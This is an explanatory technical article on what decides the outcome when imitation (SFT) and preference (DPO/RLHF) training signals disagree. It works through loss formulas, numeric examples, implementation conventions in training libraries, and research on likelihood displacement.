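# What Decides the Winner When Imitation and Preference Signals Disagree

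## The two training signals and the ways they can disagree

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next word across a vast collection of documents. Developers then refine it with two further kinds of data. A demonstration pairs a prompt with a good answer that a person or a stronger model wrote, and the network learns to copy it. A comparison pairs a prompt with two answers and a judgement about which is better, and the network learns to favour the better one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a standard process that uses both, partly because demonstrations usually cost more to collect. The two kinds of data can favour different answers, in which case some part of the training procedure determines which prevails.

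### The probability of an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $m$ tokens, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. Real answers often have hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, and longer answers tend to have smaller ones. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

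### The imitation loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at some task, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. The imitation loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the demonstrated answers, averaged over the data:

$$L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

An answer with probability 0.36 contributes 1.02 to this loss, and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11. Minimising it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

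A model reaches the lowest possible imitation loss when it gives each answer at the same rate as the demonstrators, which is often not what developers want. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to know about the misconception, but they do not want it to assert it in half of its answers.

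### The preference losses

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes fine-tuning as treating a curated answer as the target, and preference training as treating a ranking as the target. A ranking provides less information than a perfect answer would, but a rater can often rank answers without being able to write a perfect one.

The usual statistical account of such judgements is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r$, and that raters choose between two answers with probabilities that depend on the gap:

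$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$, and a rejected answer $y_l$. A reward gap of 1 means that raters pick the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Because these predictions depend only on the gap, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, so comparisons alone can't show how good an answer is in absolute terms.

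Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to a set of preference pairs. The language model then samples answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

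The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over answers sampled from the model, of the log-ratio between the model's current probability for an answer and that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. A large $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference model heavily.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model and without sampling. The model that minimises the RLHF loss has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, which leaves

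$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. When training starts from the reference model, the ratios for the chosen and rejected answers both equal 1, and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The loss falls as the model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one rise above the reference model's odds. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller departure from the reference model is enough to reduce the loss by the same amount.

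### Gradients and cosine similarity

A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Two losses on the same model have two gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and their cosine similarity measures how far these point the same way:

$$\cos(g_1,g_2)=\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

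The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means that a small step on one loss leaves the other roughly unchanged, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Gradients with a negative cosine similarity are called conflicting, because a small step on one loss that lowers it raises the other.

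If a model has two parameters and the gradients of its two losses are $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,2)$, the cosine similarity between the gradients is −0.14. Subtracting $0.01g_1$ from the parameters lowers the first loss by about 0.1 and raises the second by about 0.01. The result of one step from one point doesn't show whether other parameter values would make both losses low.

For a demonstrated answer $y$, the imitation gradient is $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The DPO gradient on a pair is $-\beta w\,[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]$, where the weight $w$ is one half at the start of training and shrinks towards zero as the odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ rise. Both consist of gradients of answer log-probabilities, so whether they disagree depends largely on which answers and prompts the two datasets contain.

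### Three kinds of disagreement

The two training signals can favor different answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. The demonstration is a five-paragraph essay on the chemistry of stains, but raters prefer two lines of instructions to the essay. The imitation loss on this prompt is lowest when the essay has probability 1, which means the short answer has probability 0. A larger network doesn't help, because the probabilities of all answers must still add up to 1.

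The simplest model of the clash gives each answer one adjustable score and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If the essay has probability 0.6, the short answer 0.3 and all other answers together 0.1, the imitation gradient and the DPO gradient have a cosine similarity of −0.97. In this model, the similarity is negative whenever the essay's probability is below 1.

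**A conflict over the amount.** Zeng and colleagues use the example of a student who owes a professor a late assignment. The good answer is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the bad one is "Just say you were busy". The apology serves both as the demonstration and as the chosen answer, so the two signals agree on the ranking. They can still differ over how probable the apology should become, because the DPO loss depends only on a ratio. With $\beta=0.1$:

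| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | DPO loss | Imitation loss on the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 1.61 |
| One outcome | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.585 | 0.69 |
| Another outcome | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.585 | 3.91 |

Both outcomes are equally good by DPO's measure, but in the last row the model gives almost no probability to the answer it was supposed to copy.

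The signals can also disagree in the other direction, with imitation holding down the probability of a good answer. Suppose a model gives good and poor answers equally often, and raters always prefer the good one. If pairs of answers are drawn from this model and ties are broken at random, the chosen answer is good in three cases out of four, so imitating the chosen answers brings the model to 75% good answers and no further. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that in general the new model's win rate against the old one is one half plus twice the variance, across the old model's answers, of each answer's average chance of being preferred. In this example the win rate is 62.5%, while a model that always gave the good answer would reach 75%.

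On similar data, DPO's target depends heavily on $\beta$. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. It is proportional to the reference probability times the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency, with the ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose 75% of the chosen answers are good and the rejected ones come from the reference model, half of whose answers are good. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes roughly similar text-generation pairs, which set a reference text against the model's own continuation. At $\beta=1$, the DPO target is 75% good answers, the same as imitation would produce. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a good answer become $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. The two gradients then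 push the same way until the model reaches 75% good answers and oppose each other beyond that, so a cosine similarity measured early in training would miss the conflict.

**A conflict over shared parameters.** A bank fine-tunes an assistant on terse, exact replies to questions about accounts. Its preference pairs come from a general chat service, where raters favoured warm, talkative answers. No prompt appears in both sets, so a model could fit both by being terse only when answering account questions. But the same parameters produce both kinds of reply, so training on the chat pairs may make the bank's answers talkative too.

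*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement, with one dataset of demonstrations and another of preference pairs. Its theoretical model scores each answer by a weighted sum of the answer's features, using the same weights for all prompts. If the two datasets involved entirely separate features, the gradients of the two losses would have a cosine similarity of zero, and training on one loss would not affect the other. If the features overlap, the similarity can be positive or negative. In the paper's toy example, one region of parameters is good for both losses, and whether training reaches it depends on the path it takes.

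### What counts as winning

One way to decide which signal won is to check which of two answers the trained model makes more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as probable as the rejected one. Four well-known open models that had been through preference training ranked only 40 to 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly. Length explains some of this, because chosen answers are often longer, and an answer's probability is a product of token probabilities that shrinks as tokens are added. Correcting for length raised the figures to 53 or 54%, but nobody knows how to sample text from length-corrected probabilities, so it is unclear what the corrected figures mean in practice.

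Ranking accuracy is also easy to confuse with DPO's success criterion, which is improvement on the reference model. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, and training moves these to 0.2 and 0.3, DPO has improved the odds, but the model still prefers the rejected answer. Imitation does little for the ranking either. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen answers alone, ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They did not find this surprising, since this training does not compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

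Users see only the text that the model samples, not these probabilities. The standard measure of sampled text is the win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath proved that win rate, up to a rescaling of the judge's preferences, is the only evaluation that respects both what raters prefer and how often the model produces each answer. But because win rate is based on raters' preferences, it doesn't show whether the demonstrations prevailed. Measuring that would require counting how often the samples resemble the demonstrations.

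The other option is to ask how far each loss ends above its own minimum. Fernando and colleagues use an optimality gap of this kind. With a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the imitation loss,

$$G_\alpha(\theta)=L_\alpha(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L_\alpha(\theta'),\qquad L_\alpha=\alpha L_{\text{NLL}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{DPO}}$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the gap for imitation alone, and $\alpha=0$ gives the gap for preference alone. A model with no gap at some weight in between is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither loss can fall further without the other rising. Subtracting the minimum matters because the minimum is often above zero. For example, if demonstrators give two different answers equally often, no model can bring the imitation loss on that prompt below 0.693. The raw gaps are still hard to compare because the imitation loss adds up over every token of an answer and can reach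 the hundreds, while the DPO loss starts at 0.693.

These measures can disagree about the same model. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example with three possible answers, in which the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. A model that gives the first answer 1%, the second 0% and the third 99% has the lowest possible DPO loss and ranks the pair correctly, yet nearly all of its samples are the third answer, which no rater ever saw. RLHF excludes this outcome because the KL penalty is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Real models give almost no answer a probability of exactly zero, so the problem is usually milder than in this example. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that preference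 training may improve the ranking of curated answers without correcting errors that arise only when the model continues its own text.

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions during training. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at successive points. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the parameters had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising and the DPO loss on held-out data kept falling, but the win rate declined. They speculate that pushing the odds of preferred over rejected responses too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Their training runs used a single preference dataset.

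## How a weighted sum of the two losses settles a dispute

The most direct way to train a model on both signals is to add the two losses and minimise the total:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)$$

Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies, since doubling both only doubles the total. The weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ in the optimality gap of Fernando and colleagues therefore correspond to a multiplier of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ here, which is 1 for an even split. In the example below, an even split leaves the raters' favourite with less than 6% of the probability, so equal weights are not necessarily a fair compromise between the two signals.

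### The balance point for two answers

Take the question about red wine again, and suppose for illustration that only two answers exist: the essay (A) and the short instructions (B). Let $s$ be the model's probability for B, and let $u=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ be its log-odds against A. A log-odds of 0 means that B has probability 50%, and a log-odds of 3 means 95%. A share $q$ of the demonstrations show B, and a share $\rho$ of the raters prefer it. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the ratio $\rho_\theta$ in the DPO formula.)

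The DPO loss depends on how far the log-odds have moved from the reference model's log-odds $u_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by $\beta$. Writing $z=\beta(u-u_{\text{ref}})$, the two losses on this prompt are

$$L_{\text{NLL}}=-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s),\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\rho\ln\sigma(z)-(1-\rho)\ln\sigma(-z)$$

As $u$ rises, the first changes at the rate $s-q$ and the second at the rate $\beta(\sigma(z)-\rho)$. The total is stationary where $\alpha$ times the first rate cancels the second:

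$$\alpha\,(s-q)=\beta\,(\rho-\sigma(z))$$

The left side is how strongly imitation pulls towards A, and the right side is how strongly preference pulls towards B. Both losses are convex in $u$, so the equation has at most one solution, which minimizes their weighted sum. At $\alpha=0$ the solution is DPO's target, $\sigma(z)=\rho$, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the demonstrators' frequency, $s=q$.

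The two signals disagree most when every demonstration shows A ($q=0$) and every rater prefers B ($\rho=1$). If the reference model is neutral between them ($u_{\text{ref}}=0$), the equation becomes $\alpha s=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$. The table gives its solution for the common setting $\beta=0.1$, and for $\beta=1$ at the same ratios.

| α/β | α when β = 0.1 | Final probability of B, β = 0.1 | Final probability of B, β = 1 |
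|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 26% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 99.98% | 77% |

B has an even chance of winning when $\alpha=\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, its chance changes sharply around this point, and cutting $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.03 makes B nearly certain to win.

The sharpness comes from the small $\beta$. The imitation pull is $\alpha s$, which can't exceed $\alpha$ however rare the essay becomes. When $\alpha$ is well below $\beta/2$, B keeps gaining until the preference pull has faded to about $\alpha$, at a log-odds of roughly $\ln(\beta/\alpha-1)/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, dividing by $\beta$ multiplies the logarithm by ten, so $\alpha=0.03$ gives a log-odds of 8.5, or odds of about 4,800 to 1. At $\beta=1$ the division has no effect, and the solution is $s=1/(1+\alpha)$.

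In this dispute, a larger $\beta$ can strengthen the preference signal because $\beta$ multiplies the DPO gradient, even though in DPO alone it also means a stronger tie to the reference model. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1 raises B from 5% to 50% to 91%.

Most real disputes are less extreme. With a neutral reference model, the two answers tie when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}=\frac{\rho-\tfrac12}{\tfrac12-q}$$

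If only 75% of raters prefer B, an imitation weight of half $\beta$ produces a tie. If the raters are unanimous but a quarter of the demonstrations show B, a tie requires a weight of twice $\beta$. These weights also change if the reference model gives one answer a higher probability than the other.

### What the two-answer model leaves out

The biggest omission is that real answers share tokens. Suppose A is "Rinse with cold water" and B is "Rinse with hot water". The first two words have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the DPO loss, which acts only from the third word onwards. The imitation loss acts on every word. Suppose the model begins with "Rinse with" 50% of the time, then continues with "cold" 60% of the time and "hot" 40%. If "water" is certain to follow, A has probability 0.30 and B has 0.20. Imitation training on A might raise the probability of "Rinse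 with" to 90% and of "cold" to 65%. B's probability would then rise to about 0.32, even though no demonstration contained B.

In a language model, the probabilities of both answers can rise together, which is impossible in the two-answer model because one answer gains only what the other loses. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to school maths problems. The probability of the incorrect solutions rose too and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

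Real models can also produce many other answers, so the probability that DPO takes from A need not go to B. Other prompts affect the same parameters, and training usually stops before it reaches the minimum. At $\alpha=0.03$ the two pulls differ by only 0.035 at the start and by less later, so a short run may end much nearer 50% than 99.98%.

### The length of the answer as a hidden weight

The balance equation assumes that both losses sum the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that DPO normally does this. Training code often averages the imitation loss over the tokens instead, which divides the effective $\alpha$ by 200 for a 200-token demonstration.

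Pang and colleagues divided the imitation term of their loss by the length of the answer, left the DPO term undivided, and set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. On a 200-token answer, the effective imitation weight is therefore 0.005, a twentieth of $\beta$. Their demonstrations were the chosen answers, so the two signals did not disagree about the ranking. But applying the same loss to the wine dispute, with a 200-token essay as the demonstration, would give the essay a probability of about two in ten trillion. Summing the imitation loss instead, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, would give it 94%. With the averaged loss, $\alpha$ would have to be 20 for the two answers to tie.

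Software libraries differ in how explicit they make this choice. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) has a weight for each loss and a separate switch for averaging that loss over tokens. The next table applies the four combinations of these switches to the wine dispute, with 200 tokens in each answer, both weights set to 1 and $\beta=0.1$.

| Imitation loss | DPO log-ratios | Final probability of B |
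|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | 5.7% |
| Averaged | Summed | over 99.99% |
| Summed | Averaged | 0.03% |
| Averaged | Averaged | 5.0% |

Averaging the DPO term divides the effective $\beta$ by 200. When both terms are averaged, the tie returns to $\alpha=\beta$, but the effective $\beta$ of 0.0005 makes the switch far more abrupt. At $\alpha=0.05$, B ends at 99.8% instead of 89%.

In TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, users list the losses they want and give each a weight. The library's *DPO Trainer* page describes the imitation entry only as the negative log-likelihood loss, which could mean a sum or an average over tokens. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published methods, indirectly suggests an average. It gives both terms of Pang and colleagues' loss a weight of 1.0, which matches their formula only if TRL averages the imitation term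 over tokens.

The same index lists an imitation weight of 0.005 with $\beta=0.01$ for another method, Regularized Preference Optimization, which is 200 times smaller than the weight in the first recipe. The two imitation terms are equally strong on a 200-token answer if the 0.005 was tuned on a loss summed over tokens, but the second is 200 times weaker if it was tuned on an averaged loss. A developer who copies either weight into code that uses the other convention will get a very different mixture.

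The weight has not always applied to the same term. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described the `rpo_alpha` option as the imitation loss together with "a weighted DPO loss". Read literally, this puts the weight on the preference term, so a setting of 0.1 would give the imitation loss ten times the weight of the DPO loss instead of a tenth of it.

Averaging the loss over each answer's tokens also changes what the model learns from demonstrations alone. Suppose half the demonstrators answer a prompt in 50 tokens and half in 350. With a summed loss, the model learns to give each answer half the time. With per-answer averaging, each token of the short answer counts seven times as much as a token of the long one, so the model learns to give the short answer 87.5% of the time. NVIDIA's ordinary fine-tuning loss avoids this by dividing every answer's loss by the number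 of tokens in the whole batch.

### A pull that fades and one that does not

So far the weights have been fixed, but the strength of the DPO pull changes as training proceeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, analysed this for the common arrangement in which the chosen answer doubles as the demonstration. The two losses then both raise the chosen answer's log-probability, and its gradient is multiplied by

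$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)+\alpha$$

where $z$ is again $\beta$ times the gain in the log-odds of chosen over rejected. The first part comes from DPO. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, while $\alpha$ stays where it is. Cho and colleagues point out that at $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, which they describe as common settings, the imitation part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part. This is a lower limit. At the start of training the factor is 20, by $z=2$ it is 84, and by $z=4$ it is over 500.

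These figures assume that the imitation loss is summed over tokens, as Cho and colleagues write it. If the loss is averaged over 200 tokens, the comparison at the start is 0.005 for imitation against 0.05 for DPO, so DPO is ten times stronger. Imitation overtakes DPO only once $z$ passes 2.9, a log-odds gain of about 29. For 200-token answers, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has to change by only about 0.15 per token to reach that point. Averaging therefore delays the point at which imitation dominates but does not necessarily prevent it.

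The imitation gradient has a constant multiplier, but the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. When the demonstration is the chosen answer, both pulls therefore weaken eventually. When the demonstration is the rejected answer, as in the wine dispute, only the DPO pull weakens. The imitation pull grows towards its full size of $\alpha$ as B becomes more likely, so the fully opposed case always has a balance point, however small $\alpha$ is.

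Cho and colleagues also drew contour maps of the combined loss, with the probability of the chosen answer on one axis and that of the rejected answer on the other. Their reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the maps look much like DPO's, where suppressing the rejected answer is enough to lower the loss. At $\alpha=1$, the loss clearly favours raising the probability of the chosen answer. At $\alpha=10$, the loss depends almost entirely on that probability, and Cho and colleagues warn that the model would move far from the reference.

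The slopes at the reference point show why. The figures below assume $\beta=0.1$, the value in their experiments.

| α | Loss reduction per unit of chosen probability gained | Loss reduction per unit of rejected probability lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO alone) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.5 |

When the two signals agree on the ranking, the weighted sum is lowest at probability 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, for every positive $\alpha$. The weight still changes the path and speed of training, and therefore where the model is when training stops. It moves the minimum only when the signals favour different answers.

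Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$. Under plain DPO, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell, and the rejected answers' fell faster. With the imitation term added, the probability of the chosen answers rose towards 100% and that of the rejected answers fell towards zero.

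They compared these with two other modifications of DPO. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. Bounded DPO, their own proposal, replaces the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the current model's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, so making the rejected answer less likely can reduce the loss only so far, and any further reduction has to come from making the chosen answer more likely. This encourages a higher probability for the chosen answer without a constant imitation term.

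The measured drift from the reference model, as KL divergence, was:

| Method | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| DPO | 372 |
| DPO with imitation term | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | 240 |
| Bounded DPO | 177 |

Cho and colleagues argue that an imitation term large enough to correct DPO's faults pulls the model away from the reference. The model they trained on the combined loss drifted far, and when asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, it produced a run of meaningless fractions. But the model trained with plain DPO drifted slightly further, so this comparison doesn't show that the imitation term caused the drift, only that the term failed to prevent it at this weight.

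The experiment is also a weak test of the gradient analysis. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, with a learning rate at least 50 times higher than in their main experiments, and made 100 passes over only about 640 examples. They built their code on TRL, and if that library averaged the imitation term, its pull in the experiment was far weaker than in their formula. In that case, the long training may explain better than the factor of ten why the chosen answers became nearly certain.

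### Imitation losses that weaken on improbable answers

The results so far depend on the shape of the imitation loss. Unlike other losses, negative log-likelihood penalises a model heavily for giving a demonstrated token a tiny probability, and so keeps pushing strongly to raise that probability.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses on the probability $p$ of each demonstrated token:

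$$f_k(p)=\frac{1-p^k}{k}$$

(They call the exponent α; it is $k$ here because it is not the mixing weight.) As $k$ approaches zero, the loss becomes $-\log p$. At $k=1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as $-p$. The network computes each token's probability from a raw score called a logit, and the pull on the demonstrated token's logit is

$$p^k(1-p)$$

The gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to the token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, which is largest when the token is least probable. For $-p$ the magnitude is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

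To see the effect on a dispute, suppose that A and B differ in a single token, and that training starts from the reference model with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The DPO pull towards B is then 0.05 at the first step, and the imitation pull towards A depends on A's starting probability:

| Starting probability of A | Pull with −log p | Pull with −p |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
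| 5% | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 |

With $-\log p$, imitation is stronger in every row, but with $-p$, preference is stronger if A starts below about 5.3%. The imbalance then grows, because each step towards B makes A less probable, which weakens the imitation pull further.

The shape of the loss can reverse the result even when the model starts undecided. In the fully opposed case with a neutral reference model, $-p$ changes the balance equation to

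$$\alpha\,s(1-s)=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$$

The left side of the equation can't exceed $\alpha/4$, so at $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=0.1$ there is no solution, and B heads for 100%. With $-\log p$ and the same weights, B settles at 34%. At $\alpha=0.25$, A wins with either $-p$ or $-\log p$, and B gets 30% and 21% respectively. Under $-p$, the outcome jumps from one winner to the other at an $\alpha$ of about 0.2, with hardly any intermediate outcomes.

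Li and colleagues trained on demonstrations alone, so these consequences for a mixed loss follow from the gradients, not from their experiments. Their experiments do show when it helps to give less weight to improbable demonstrations. They compared three domains that differ in how well pretraining had prepared the models, measured by the average probability a model assigned to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning.

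In mathematics this average was about 0.8, and $-p$ did much better. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, averaged 32.8% on five benchmarks after training with $-p$ and 17.0% after training with $-\log p$. Most of the difference came from the least probable tokens. Training with $-\log p$ but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 raised the same model's score to 32.0%. In a dispute, a cutoff like this would remove the imitation pull entirely once the demonstrated token's probability fell below the threshold.

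On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well. The third domain was puzzles built on "figfonts", which are large letters formed from keyboard characters. The models gave the demonstrated tokens in these puzzles an average probability of only about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with $-\log p$ and none after training with $-p$. The formula explains this failure, because at $p=0.01$ the pull from $-p$ is a hundredth of the pull from $-\log p$.

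The better loss to use in a mixture therefore depends on why the demonstrations are improbable. If they contain errors, or wording the model should avoid, $-p$ lets the preference signal override them. If they contain something new, such as a bank's unusual house style, the model may not learn it under $-p$, even if raters don't oppose it.

The discount seems to hurt larger models less. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and had a judge compare the results, $-\log p$ did better at 3 billion parameters, but $-p$ improved relative to it as the models grew to 14 billion. Developers can try $-p$ without writing a new loss by using TRL's dynamic fine-tuning setting, which multiplies each token's negative log-likelihood by the token's current probability. The setting treats that probability as a constant, so the gradient is exactly that of $-p$.

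## Adding imitation of the preferred answer to preference training

When the chosen answer is also the demonstration, the imitation and preference losses both favour it over the rejected answer. Developers still add the imitation term because DPO often makes the chosen answer less probable. Cho and colleagues trace the combined loss to three papers from 2024, including the technical report on NVIDIA's large language model Nemotron-4 340B.

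### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. DPO permits this because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. The lost probability has to go to other answers. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

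Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, the initial fine-tuning, or the number of examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. For each prompt, the model had to answer whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

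| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The last row is benign because the model only switched to other ways of writing the same word. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to tokens that meant something quite different.

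The explanation lies in how a network computes its logits. It converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and stores another list, the unembedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's unembedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

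Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +1. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", it ends with 53%, 46% and 0.4%. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, so the DPO loss falls. But moving away from "Never" also moves the embedding away from negation in general, which shifts probability from "No" to "Yes".

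For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen answers fell, except in the lowest-scoring group, where it rose. Edit distance, the amount of text that must change to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one.

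### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the same problem in terms of gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, and for a small step the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

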